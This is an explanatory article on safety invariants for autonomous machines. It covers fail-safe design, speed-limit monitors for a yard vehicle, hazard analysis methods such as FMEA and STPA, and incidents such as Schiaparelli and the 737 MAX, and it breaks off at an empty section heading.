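# Designing Autonomous Systems Against Safety-Invariant Violations as Well as Crashes

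## Safety invariants and the limits of failing safe

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless vehicle, drone or robot arm, whose software senses its surroundings and decides how it moves, with little or no human control. Because these machines can injure people, engineers usually design them to stop when the software breaks down. This safeguard does not help when the software keeps running but moves the machine dangerously.

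If the driving program of a small driverless vehicle aborts in a yard where people are loading pallets, the brakes come on and the vehicle stays still until somebody restarts it. If the program runs normally but drives past the loaders at 8 metres per second (m/s) where the limit is 5, nothing stops the vehicle. Hutchison, Zizyte and other robotics testers at Carnegie Mellon University made this comparison in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (2018), writing that a vehicle speeding near its operators "can cause a lot more harm" than one that aborts and stops.

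A speed limit of this kind is a safety invariant, a property that a computer can check and that must hold at all times for the system to count as safe. An invariant can also involve time. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues give the example of a robot that must stop completely within two seconds of someone engaging the emergency brake. They acknowledge that "software shall not crash" could also count as an invariant, but keep the word for "safety properties beyond the absence of software crashes". The narrower meaning is useful because designers already have ways of catching software crashes.

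### Software crash, hang, violation, collision

In a software crash, a program ends unexpectedly, typically leaving an error code or a memory dump. In a hang, the program is still there but has stopped communicating or responding. Another program can detect either failure without knowing anything about driving, by checking whether the process has vanished from the operating system's list or its messages have stopped. Hutchison and colleagues could usually detect both this way.

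A violation is any period in which a safety invariant is false, whether or not anyone is harmed. A collision is physical contact between the system and a person, an object or a part of itself (a robot arm can strike its own base). Either can happen without the other. A vehicle driving at 8 m/s across an empty yard is in violation even though it hits nothing. If a forklift backs into a parked vehicle, the vehicle has been in a collision without violating any of its own invariants. Fail-safe design deals with violations caused by software crashes, such as when a speed controller crashes and leaves the motor running at its last setting.

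### What fail-safe design promises

Engineers use terms such as "fail-safe" loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed publications on vehicles and found that many used these terms without defining them, while others gave overlapping or conflicting definitions. They define a safe state as one in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". In their taxonomy, a system is fail-safe if, when a fault occurs, it gives up its normal function and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. A fail-operational system carries on after the fault with at least its normal performance. A fail-degraded system falls between the two and continues at reduced performance, as when a car with an engine fault drives home at low speed.

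A fail-silent component stops producing output when it fails, so wrong values cannot spread through the system. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (2022) treats fail-silent, fail-safe and fail-operational as successively stricter demands. A fail-silent component must go quiet, a fail-safe one must also reach a safe state, and a fail-operational one must keep functioning. Stolte and colleagues drop fail-silent from their scheme, partly because the literature does not separate it cleanly from fail-safe and partly because silence on a line that should always carry a signal is itself information. The second reason is also why designers like the property. If the brakes stay off only while a regular "heartbeat" message arrives from the driving program, they apply when the messages stop.

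The right label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car that steers electronically with two motors. After a fault, one motor goes limp by design, which makes that motor fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely. The label also holds only for the faults someone has considered, and a single unconsidered combination of faults is enough to invalidate the claim that the whole system is fail-safe.

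For road vehicles, the safe state is often called the minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, describes it as a stable, stopped condition and gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, brake gently and switch on its hazard lights, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might stop where it is.

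The two terms are not quite interchangeable. Stolte and colleagues point out that a vehicle can reach the stopped condition its designers planned and still pose an unacceptable risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) keeps their distinction. The distinction matters in practice because stopping is easily mistaken for safety. A car stopped in a live motorway lane can be hit, and a drone that cuts its motors in mid-air will fall. The comparison between the aborted vehicle and the speeding one depends on the machine being safe when it stands still.

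The terminology is still changing. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Draft guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* uses the term "mitigation risk condition", in which it expects the vehicle to be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Here, a safe state means a condition of acceptable risk that the system can reach and hold, so a stop counts as a safe state only if its risk is acceptable and the system can hold it.

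### Why a violation does not trigger the fail-safe response

A fail-safe response needs something to trigger it. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom Stolte and colleagues cite, defines a real-time system as fail-safe if it can detect failures and then quickly reach a safe state. The yard vehicle detects a failure when the driving program's heartbeat goes missing. At 8 m/s, the program is still healthy, sends its heartbeat messages on time and uses no more memory than usual, so the brakes stay off.

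*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) calls a failure "signaled" when the system detects it and issues a warning, and "unsignaled" otherwise. It also separates timing failures, where output comes too early or too late, from content failures, where the output itself is wrong. When software crashes, its output usually stops. A command to drive at 8 m/s is a content failure that arrives on time, so a detector that checks only timing will pass it.

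A safety-invariant violation can have an ordinary cause. In one robot that Hutchison and colleagues tested, the software compared the current speed with the limit. When the speed reading became NaN ("not a number", the value computers use for an undefined result), the comparison came out false, as comparisons with NaN generally do. The software therefore never detected that the robot was over the limit, and the robot sped up indefinitely. The program did not end or freeze, and the speed check ran every time.

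Sometimes every calculation is correct. Avižienis et al. observe that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable, in which case the fault lies in the specification. If the specification omits the fact that people load pallets in the yard on weekday mornings, the driving program may drive at exactly the speed its designers asked for and still endanger them. Definitions of fail-safe behaviour do not help here; those of Stolte and colleagues explicitly presume that the specification is sufficient.

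In a railway incident in Wales, the fail-safe response itself set up the violation. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, traces the incident to the night of 19 October 2017, when a train's equipment requested a stretch of track that the signalling computer had already given to another train. The computer restarted, which its designers had chosen as the safe response, and withheld permission to move while it did so. The restart also wiped the temporary speed restrictions from its memory. A second computer should have reloaded them, but one thread of its program had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, while the rest kept running.

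The failed thread should also have updated the signallers' display, so the screen went on showing the restrictions from before the restart, all flagged green, and the button for resuming service became active. The signallers made the check their procedures required and let the trains run. The next morning, four trains crossed the line without the restrictions. One of them travelled at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction meant to give people at a level crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt, and the driver of that train reported that something was wrong with the cab display.

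Part of one program had stopped, but the only error message appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where no staff normally sit, so nothing alerted the people running the railway to the failure. RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, said, "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed".

Brakes that can stop the vehicle after a software crash can generally stop it for speeding as well, if the system detects speeding and treats it as a failure. The weakness is therefore in what triggers the brakes. But the fail-safe design does not include a speeding detector. Designers have to set the limit at 5 m/s and then build something that measures the speed and acts on it.

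Avižienis et al. call a system "fail-safe" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. By that standard, a vehicle that can speed past people is not fail-safe, however well it handles a software crash. Because the term can hide which failures were considered, anyone judging a design described as fail-safe should ask which ones the claim covers.

### What 3 m/s of excess speed does

The yard vehicle has a speed limit of 5 m/s (18 km/h). Its brakes act 0.3 seconds after its sensors register an obstacle, then slow it by 4 m/s every second. This example assumes level ground and brakes that reach full force at once.

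During the delay *t* the vehicle covers the distance *v·t* at its original speed *v*. Once it is braking at a constant rate *a*, it takes *v/a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/2*a*. The stopping distance is the sum:

*d = v·t + v²/2a*

At 5 m/s that gives 1.5 m plus 3.1 m, or 4.6 m. At 8 m/s it gives 2.4 m plus 8.0 m, or 10.4 m. A 60 per cent increase in speed more than doubles the stopping distance because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

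If an obstacle is 4.7 m ahead, the vehicle that keeps to its limit stops about 8 cm short of it. The speeding vehicle travels 2.4 m before its brakes act, which leaves 2.3 m for braking. Its speed after braking over a distance *s* is the square root of *v*² − 2*as*, here the square root of 64 − 18.4, so it hits the obstacle at about 6.8 m/s, which is faster than the other vehicle ever travelled.

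| Speed | Delay before braking | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Obstacle at 4.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.5 m | 3.1 m | 4.6 m | stops just short |
| 8 m/s | 0.3 s | 2.4 m | 8.0 m | 10.4 m | hits at 6.8 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 0.8 s | 4.0 m | 3.1 m | 7.1 m | hits at 4.4 m/s |

In the last row, the vehicle obeys its speed limit but violates a different invariant because its internal messages arrive half a second late. This delay adds 2.5 m to the stopping distance. Zizyte and colleagues also found violations of this kind, in components that sent messages less often than they should. The link to harm is less direct than with speeding, but they argue that late messages invalidate the timing analysis that supports the system's safety case.

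The same arithmetic applies to the fail-safe stop. If the driving program crashes while the vehicle is doing 8 m/s and the brakes come on automatically after the usual 0.3 s, the vehicle still needs 10.4 m to stop. A designer who kept people 5 m away because the emergency stop takes 4.6 m was assuming the vehicle would stay within the speed limit. A safety-invariant violation can therefore do harm on its own, and it can also leave the protection against software crashes too weak to work.

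### Is the risk "unmitigatable"?

The 2018 and 2021 Carnegie Mellon papers argue for treating violations as failures separate from software crashes. The evidence came from robustness testing, which feeds a system invalid or exceptional inputs to see whether it fails. In one ground-vehicle platform, 22 of the 27 bugs showed up only through invariant checks. The 2021 paper also argues that a system can be designed to fail safe after a software crash, whereas violations such as speeding "pose an explicit and unmitigatable risk to safety".

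Taken literally, that claim is wrong, and the group's own earlier work is the best evidence against it. In their slides *Building Safer UGVs with Run-time Safety Invariants*, Wagner, Koopman and colleagues (2009) already used the term "safety invariants" for unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). Their example was an operator's speed limit, with a separate monitor that stops the vehicle if it goes too fast. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* adds that the monitor could also slow the vehicle. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) reported "significant success" with the approach and gave the overspeed shutdown as an example. They gave no figures for how often it worked or how often it stopped the vehicle needlessly, so their report is evidence that mitigation is possible but doesn't show how well it works. Philip Koopman is an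 author of all these sources and of the 2021 paper.

The sentence holds for a system with no independent check. If the only component that has the speed limit is the one breaking it, nothing else in the vehicle can respond. Such systems may well be common. A monitor can only enforce a limit that someone has written down, and Zizyte and colleagues report that most of the systems they tested had no testable safety specification among their design documents.

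### The order of work

To close the gap, designers first identify the hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm under some conditions in the surroundings. Driving at 8 m/s is a hazard in a yard where people walk. They specify each limit as an invariant and build a monitor to check the vehicle's behaviour against it. Since the yard vehicle needs 4.6 m to stop even at its permitted speed, they must also calculate how early the monitor has to intervene. Next they choose the response, which need not be a full stop. They test the whole system by injecting faults, and once the vehicle is in use they watch for violations that the earlier work missed.

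Wagner and colleagues followed a similar process in 2009, in eight steps. They put electromechanical safeguards ahead of any software monitor and added each new safeguard to the fault model, because a monitor can also fail, for example by misreading the speed. The last step was to test the monitor against its requirements. The Welsh signalling system shows why the work has to continue after that. It had been fully in service since March 2011, and was restarting itself 10 to 12 times a year by 2017, before a driver's report exposed the flaw.

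## Finding failures in which the system keeps running

The usual way to identify how a machine could fail is to consider what happens when each part breaks. This method finds dead sensors and aborted programs, but it easily misses the yard vehicle driving at 8 m/s, because that can happen without any part breaking.

Across 11 robotics projects, Hutchison and colleagues found about 69 per cent of the bugs by noticing that a program had crashed or hung. But when a system had no safety specification, the testers had little else to check. In one system that had a specification, 64 per cent of the bugs were violations that checking for crashes and hangs would have missed.

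### What other components receive

A better starting point is the output that other components receive from the component they depend on. That output may be missing, for instance because a speed sensor's cable has worked loose. It may be late, so that a reading gives the vehicle's speed from half a second ago. Or it may be wrong, such as a reading of 3 m/s when the vehicle is moving at 6 m/s.

Output can also match the design and still be wrong for the situation. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Its software kept the braking systems off until certain conditions indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. Thomas (2018) gives these conditions as 6.3 tons of load on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. One side of the aircraft touched down first and the wheels slid on the water, so the wheel brakes stayed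 off for 4 seconds and reverse thrust for 9. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

Finally, one message can reach different receivers as different values. If the speed sensor's signal is electrically weak, the driving program might read 6 m/s and the brake controller 4 m/s. Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* calls this a Byzantine fault and notes that such faults have occurred in critical aircraft electronics. A receiver cannot detect the problem from its own copy alone. In one of the NASA case studies in the paper, monitors with redundant sensors exchanged their readings and took a majority vote, which let the system tolerate one such fault.

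### Six faults in the yard vehicle's speed control

Suppose a wheel sensor on the yard vehicle sends a speed reading every 50 milliseconds (ms). The driving program compares each reading with a limit from a configuration file, then commands the vehicle to brake or to accelerate at up to 2 m/s per second. A crash detector monitors the driving program's heartbeat.

| Fault | Effect | Does the crash detector notice? | Invariant that would catch it |
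|---|---|---|---|
| Speed message missing | The program keeps using the last reading and may go on accelerating | Only if the driving program stops too | A new reading arrives at least every 100 ms |
| Reading stale by half a second | The vehicle reaches 6 m/s before the reading shows 5 | No | No reading is more than 100 ms old when the program uses it |
| Reading stuck at 3 m/s | The vehicle keeps accelerating and passes 8 m/s within 2.5 seconds | No | The reading agrees with a second speed measurement to within 0.5 m/s |
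| Reading is NaN | The program never finds the vehicle over the limit | No | The reading is a finite number in the physically possible range |
| Wrong sign | 6 m/s appears as −6, which is below the limit | No | Speed, ignoring its sign, never exceeds 5 m/s |
| Wrong limit loaded | The vehicle drives at 8 m/s, as instructed | No | Speed never exceeds a separately stored limit of 5 m/s |

The sign error occurred in a robotic vehicle that Hutchison and colleagues tested. The software compared the vehicle's speed with the limit without first taking the absolute value, so the bug appeared only in reverse. A designer who copied that comparison into a monitor would copy the bug as well.

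Every fault in the table can push the true speed past 5 m/s, but a single speed-limit invariant is enough only if the monitor can measure the true speed. If it reads the same wheel sensor as the program it monitors, a reading stuck at 3 m/s will be within the limit for both programs, whatever the true speed is. The invariants about freshness, range and agreement check whether the reading is reliable enough to compare with the limit.

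The table also covers only one fault at a time, so it will not find dangers that require two faults together. This is a reasonable start, since 42 per cent of the bugs that Hutchison and colleagues examined needed only a single faulty value in a single message field.

### Two landers that shut down their engines too early

A missing range check contributed to the crash of the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander on Mars on 19 October 2016. According to the agency's 2017 inquiry report, the lander swung harder than expected after its parachute opened, and the unit measuring its rotation stayed at the top of its range for about a second. The navigation software treated those readings as real and calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

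Meanwhile, a radar was measuring the distance to the ground along a slanted line. To turn that distance into a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of an angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative, so the calculated height was below the surface of Mars. Nothing on board checked whether that was plausible. The software released the parachute, fired the braking thrusters for about three seconds and switched to its landed mode while the lander was still about 3.7 km up. Hutchison and colleagues put the loss at $350 million.

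A simple invariant such as "height is never negative during descent" would not have helped NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that the sensors on its legs gave false touchdown signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but it was missing from the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. A range check would have accepted the signal because it was a legitimate value. Catching the error required checking the signal against a second source, for example with a rule that the engines stay on while the measured height is above a few metres.

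### Four ways to search

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's components and how each could fail, why, and what the failure would do to the whole system. The table of speed faults is a small FMEA. The method examines individual parts thoroughly, and it covers wrong values if analysts list them alongside "stops working". *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) says that FMEA's general limitation is that it considers only a single cause for each effect. FMEA also gives analysts little reason to consider cases like Warsaw, where every part worked.

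Fault tree analysis runs the other way. The analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND and OR. For the yard vehicle, a minimal tree might be:

*speeding among people = wrong limit loaded OR (speed reading too low AND second measurement missing or wrong)*

The smallest sets of causes that are enough to produce the event are called minimal cut sets. There are two here, and one contains only a single cause, loading the wrong limit, which produces the event however many speed sensors the vehicle has. Fault trees are good at exposing such weak points and at handling combinations of causes, but they don't help with an unwanted event that nobody has thought to put at the top.

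A finished tree can also be translated into rules for monitoring the system as it runs. Cardoso, Ferrando and Fisher (2022), in *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification*, did this for a simulated rover inspecting a nuclear facility, with "the rover is damaged by radiation" at the top of the tree. They gave each node below the top an event that a monitor could observe, then translated the gates into rules. An AND gate became a rule satisfied when all its events occurred in any order, while a sequential AND gate required them in a set order. The trees have no explicit notion of time, so a limit such as "within two seconds" would have to be specified separately.

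A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured meeting, usually of five or six people with a leader. They apply guide words to each part of the design intent, typically "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early", "late", "part of", "as well as" and "other than". Applied to the speed reading, "no" leads to the missing message, "late" to the stale one and "reverse" to the wrong sign. "Other than" might lead somebody to NaN. No guide word clearly suggests a stuck reading, so the team has to think of it themselves. Primatech, a consultancy, says that important deviations can be difficult to identify and that the method's apparent structure can create a "deceptive sense of security". A more basic problem is that the team looks for departures from the design intent, so speeding at 8 m/s does not count as a deviation if the designers intended that speed.

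System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and leaving component names out of them, so "vehicle exceeds 5 m/s where people walk" qualifies but "brake failure" does not. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint. In this example, the constraint is "vehicle must not exceed 5 m/s where people walk", which is almost a safety invariant.

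Next they draw the control structure, showing which controllers issue which commands and what feedback comes back. Then they look for commands that would be unsafe in some context, and finally for scenarios that could produce those commands. Such scenarios include a failed sensor, late feedback, or a controller whose internal model of the vehicle no longer matches reality.

### Unsafe ways to accelerate and brake

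STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the yard vehicle's two main commands, they might look like this:

| | Accelerate | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The vehicle stays put in a forklift lane while a forklift approaches | The vehicle does not brake with a person 5 m ahead |
| Given | The vehicle accelerates while already at 5 m/s | The vehicle brakes hard while carrying a tall, loose load |
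| Too early, too late or out of order | The vehicle moves off before the loaders have stepped clear | The brakes act 0.8 seconds after the sensors register an obstacle, instead of 0.3 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The vehicle goes on accelerating after reaching 5 m/s | The brakes release while the vehicle is still rolling towards someone |

Leveson and Thomas insist that each entry state the condition that makes the command unsafe, because most commands are unsafe only in some contexts. Accelerating, for example, is normal for a vehicle and becomes unsafe only at a certain speed or with certain people nearby. "The controller brakes, causing a collision" is a common mistake because it gives a result instead of a condition. Commands with a quantity attached need extra care, because braking at the right moment but too gently is also unsafe.

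Braking hard can even throw a load onto the people the vehicle was stopping for.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe command "provably complete", but a team filling in the table may still not think of the loose load.

### How the methods compare

Leveson and Thomas also write that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Two studies by other researchers support only part of this claim.

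Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on one forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not react. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. Eleven of the STPA hazards corresponded to 13 of the FMEA ones, because some of STPA's were broader. STPA alone found another 11 and FMEA alone another 8, making 30 distinct hazards in all. The eight that STPA missed are evidence against the claim that it finds everything. FMEA also did about as well on software errors, which are supposed to be STPA's strength. STPA described causes in more detail, especially messages that arrived late or not at all.

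In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) asked 21 students, in three groups of seven, to derive software safety requirements for a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each group used each safety analysis technique once, on a different system each time.

| Method | Mean share of all requirements reported | Mean share of requirement types covered | Mean time |
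|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 min |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 min |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 min |

STPA scored highest on both measures of thoroughness, but it also took the students the longest. They may have needed more time than they had, because each session was limited to two hours. The three unrounded figures in the first column add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers pooled the groups' lists to get the total. If so, the column shows only which method produced the longest list. Nobody checked the lists against a known set of dangers, and most of the students had no background in safety analysis.

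The most favourable evidence comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 experts from regulators and other aviation bodies learned STPA, applied it to real systems and recommended its adoption. The report also collects past uses, including one in which STPA revealed 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour in a Rolls-Royce engine control system that had already been through the standard analyses and two years of flight testing. This evidence may favour STPA, however, because the past uses are a selection of published ones, Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

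Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, urged similar caution about an earlier study that compared STPA with ARP 4761, the aircraft industry's guideline for safety assessment, by reworking one example from the guideline. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Ladkin (2014) considered this a standard way to compare methods and agreed that the traditional methods needed improving, but he was wary of generalising from one example.

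STPA has practical drawbacks too. It can generate more unsafe control actions than a team can handle at once, and *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) proposes a way to rank them. New users may get stuck when building scenarios, and Thomas (2025) tries to solve this with a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*. Thomas and Van Houdt say a project should have an expert facilitator, a role that typically takes years of experience. For robots, *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023) found that real-world examples and practical guidance were still hard to find.

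STPA is still a reasonable choice for finding violations, because it is the only one of the four methods that routinely has analysts look for unsafe commands from healthy components. But Sulaman and colleagues found eight hazards only with FMEA, which is a good reason to use both, with STPA for the vehicle's commands and FMEA for the messages those commands rely on. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022), which looks at automatic emergency braking, also discusses combining methods.

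### MCAS and the underrated hazard

Analysts must judge a hazard correctly as well as find it. On Boeing's 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that a miscalibrated replacement sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, part of the plane's flight-control software, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators reported that its left sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. On both flights, the software was running and doing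 what its designers had specified.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might move the tail when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that the company had rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In the simulator tests behind that rating, Boeing moved the tail but did not reproduce the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. A false reading also sets off several cockpit warnings, which the test pilots did not face, so they had an easier problem to solve than the airline crews did.

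An FMEA of the sensor should include a row for "reads too high." The effect column is correct only if the analyst traces that reading to every component that uses it and adds up the effects. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This is an agreement invariant, like the one for the yard vehicle's stuck reading.

Most of the experts Thomas and Van Houdt surveyed believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice. They may be right, but they gave that opinion after the problems were known.

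### Malfunction or inadequate function

Two international standards for road vehicles divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, whether caused by hardware failures or by mistakes in the design or code. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from functions that work as built but are inadequate, either because the specification left something out or because the sensors or algorithms can't handle conditions on the road. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

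A speed violation can fall under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. If the yard vehicle were a road vehicle, a speed reading stuck at 3 m/s would be a malfunction under ISO 26262. So would the missing absolute value, because the code does not do what its designers intended. If the designers specified 8 m/s because nobody had told them about the loaders, the vehicle would have no malfunction and the problem would fall under ISO 21448. A camera's inability to read a temporary speed sign in low sun would also fall under ISO 21448.

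Companies often give the two standards to different teams, and both teams can miss a speeding vehicle if one finds no malfunction and the other assumes that the vehicle will keep to its limit. An invariant such as "Speed never exceeds 5 m/s in the loading area" avoids this problem because a vehicle travelling there at 8 m/s violates it, whatever the cause.

STPA covers both kinds of cause, but its terminology differs from that of the standards. Mallya (2015) used STPA to work through the hazard analysis in Part 3 of ISO 26262, with a battery management system as the example, and named this difference as one of the main challenges for manufacturers.

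### The ranked list

The search should end in a list of hazards, ordered by how urgently they need attention. FMEA has a traditional formula for this, the risk priority number:

*risk priority number = severity × probability of occurrence × detectability*

Sulaman and colleagues score each of the three factors from 1 to 5, so the product lies between 1 and 125. The formula is easy to use but can mislead badly. A potentially fatal failure with scores of 5, 1 and 4 gets 20, the same as a minor one with scores of 2, 2 and 5. The direction of the last scale, detection, matters even more for safety-invariant violations. In the version they describe, a 5 means that existing controls will very probably detect the cause, so silent failures rank lower. For violations, a high score should mean that detection is unlikely, as it does in many versions of FMEA.

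The probability score is doubtful for software in any case. Leveson and Thomas argue that software does not fail at random, as such a score requires, and it is hard to see how anyone would estimate the chance that somebody loads the wrong speed limit. ISO 26262 classifies hazards without a failure probability, using the severity of the harm, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the people involved could avoid the harm. A designer can find the second of these for the yard by counting how often people work there.

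On that basis, the list for the yard vehicle might begin like this:

| Rank | Hazard | How it could arise with the software running | Candidate invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vehicle exceeds 5 m/s where people walk | Stuck, NaN or wrong-sign reading; wrong limit; accelerating for too long | Speed in either direction never exceeds 5 m/s in the loading area |
| 2 | The vehicle is too close to a person or object to stop in time | Braking late, too gently or not at all | The clear distance ahead is always greater than the stopping distance |
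| 3 | The vehicle moves while someone is loading it | Accelerating too early | Speed is zero whenever the loading gate is open |
| 4 | The vehicle blocks a forklift lane | Braking for too long; failing to accelerate | The vehicle never stands in the lane for more than 10 seconds |

Either of the first two hazards could kill someone. Speeding ranks first because it also lengthens the stopping distance, which makes the second hazard more likely. Blocking the lane ranks last because a forklift driver can usually see the vehicle and stop.

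Goodloe argues that a monitor's rules should come from system-level requirements and assumptions that experts in the field have validated. The third column makes this validation easier because someone who knows the yard can see why each rule is there and say what is missing. The invariants are still candidates. The first one, for example, leaves open where the loading area begins and whether a single noisy reading of 5.1 m/s counts as a violation.

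## Writing a safety rule that a computer can check

Two engineers could program the rule "Speed in either direction never exceeds 5 m/s in the loading area" differently. For example, if one checks every reading and the other averages the speed over a second, they could disagree about whether the yard vehicle broke the rule.

### From "do not speed" to a checkable rule

Engineers first have to agree which quantity the rule limits and how to measure it. They also need to settle where the rule applies, how much measurement error to allow, and how long an excess must last to count as a violation.

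| Decision | Choice for the yard vehicle | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Speed over the ground, in any direction | Stopping distance depends on it |
| Measurement | Wheel sensor read every 50 ms and compared with a second sensor | One sensor can stick at a low value |
| Place | Any part of the vehicle is inside the mapped loading area | The front of the vehicle reaches people first |
| Tolerance | 0.1 m/s | This is the sensor's largest normal error |
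| Duration | Longer than 100 ms | One bad reading should not stop the vehicle |

The tolerance can be added to the 5 m/s limit or subtracted from it. With a threshold of 5.1 m/s, a vehicle driving at exactly 5 m/s never causes a false trip, but one driving at 5.2 m/s can pass, and it needs 4.9 m to stop instead of 4.6 m. If people's safety depends on the vehicle stopping within 4.6 m, the threshold has to be 4.9 m/s, and the driving program must aim for a lower speed, such as 4.7 m/s.

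The rule counts excess speed as a violation only after it has lasted 100 ms. At its full acceleration of 2 m/s per second, the vehicle gains 0.2 m/s in that time, so the stopping-distance calculation also has to include that gain.

Some rules cannot be checked because the system does not output the necessary data. *Runtime Monitoring* (Nickovic, Brockmeyer and Teige, 2019), a guide to turning written requirements into monitors, points out that the monitor must be able to observe every signal the rule mentions. If the yard vehicle does not report its position, no monitor can determine whether it is in the loading area. The designers must then add a position signal or apply the 5 m/s limit everywhere.

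### Where the limits come from

The 5 m/s itself can come from physics. Suppose the vehicle's sensors reliably detect a person 4.7 m away. Setting the stopping distance equal to the detection distance *d* and solving for speed gives:

*v = a(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)*

With a delay *t* of 0.3 s and braking *a* of 4 m/s per second, the highest safe speed is 5.05 m/s. If heavy rain cuts the detection distance to 3 m, the highest safe speed falls to 3.8 m/s. A fixed limit of 5 m/s is therefore valid only when the detection distance is long enough.

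Other limits come from a machine's documentation. Zizyte and colleagues used online manuals to find the limits for the open-source robots they tested. One of them, a warehouse robot called Fetch, bent several of its arm joints past their documented angles after receiving malformed values.

When the documents gave no limit for the time between messages, the testers estimated one from normal behaviour, for example by tripling the longest normal gap. In one ground-vehicle platform, such an estimate helped them find potential infinite loops. But an estimated limit only describes what is usual. If the yard vehicle's speed messages normally arrive at most 60 ms apart, tripling that gives a limit of 180 ms. At its speed limit the vehicle travels 0.9 m in that time, and somebody still has to work out whether that distance is acceptable.

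The remaining limits come from hazard analysis and law, usually as ordinary sentences with words such as "promptly" and "safe distance" that somebody has to replace with numbers.

### Common types of invariant

Hutchison and colleagues divide invariants into simple and complex ones. A simple invariant compares one quantity with a bound. A complex one relates several quantities or involves time, as in their example that fans should never be off for more than 10 seconds while the motors are on. Four types come up in many kinds of machine:

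| Type | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Speed never exceeds 5 m/s; a joint never bends past 90 degrees | One measurement and a bound |
| Timeliness | A speed reading arrives at least every 100 ms; the planner responds to a new obstacle within 200 ms | Message timestamps |
| Self-collision | The arm never touches the robot's own body | Joint positions and a model of the robot's shape |
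| Mode consistency | The vehicle never moves while its loading gate is open | The reported mode and a measurement that should agree with it |

To check for self-collision, engineers put an imaginary box around each part of the robot and test in a simulator whether any boxes overlap. Zizyte and colleagues found that an invalid joystick message could make the arm of the Niryo One robot hit its own body. They reported a similar bug in another robot to its developers, who did not fix it. The collision later happened in real use and damaged the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair.

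Mode consistency is easy to overlook because each signal can look normal by itself. A speed of 2 m/s is acceptable, and so is an open gate. The two together are a violation, which only a rule that checks both signals can detect.

### Three faults in speed checks

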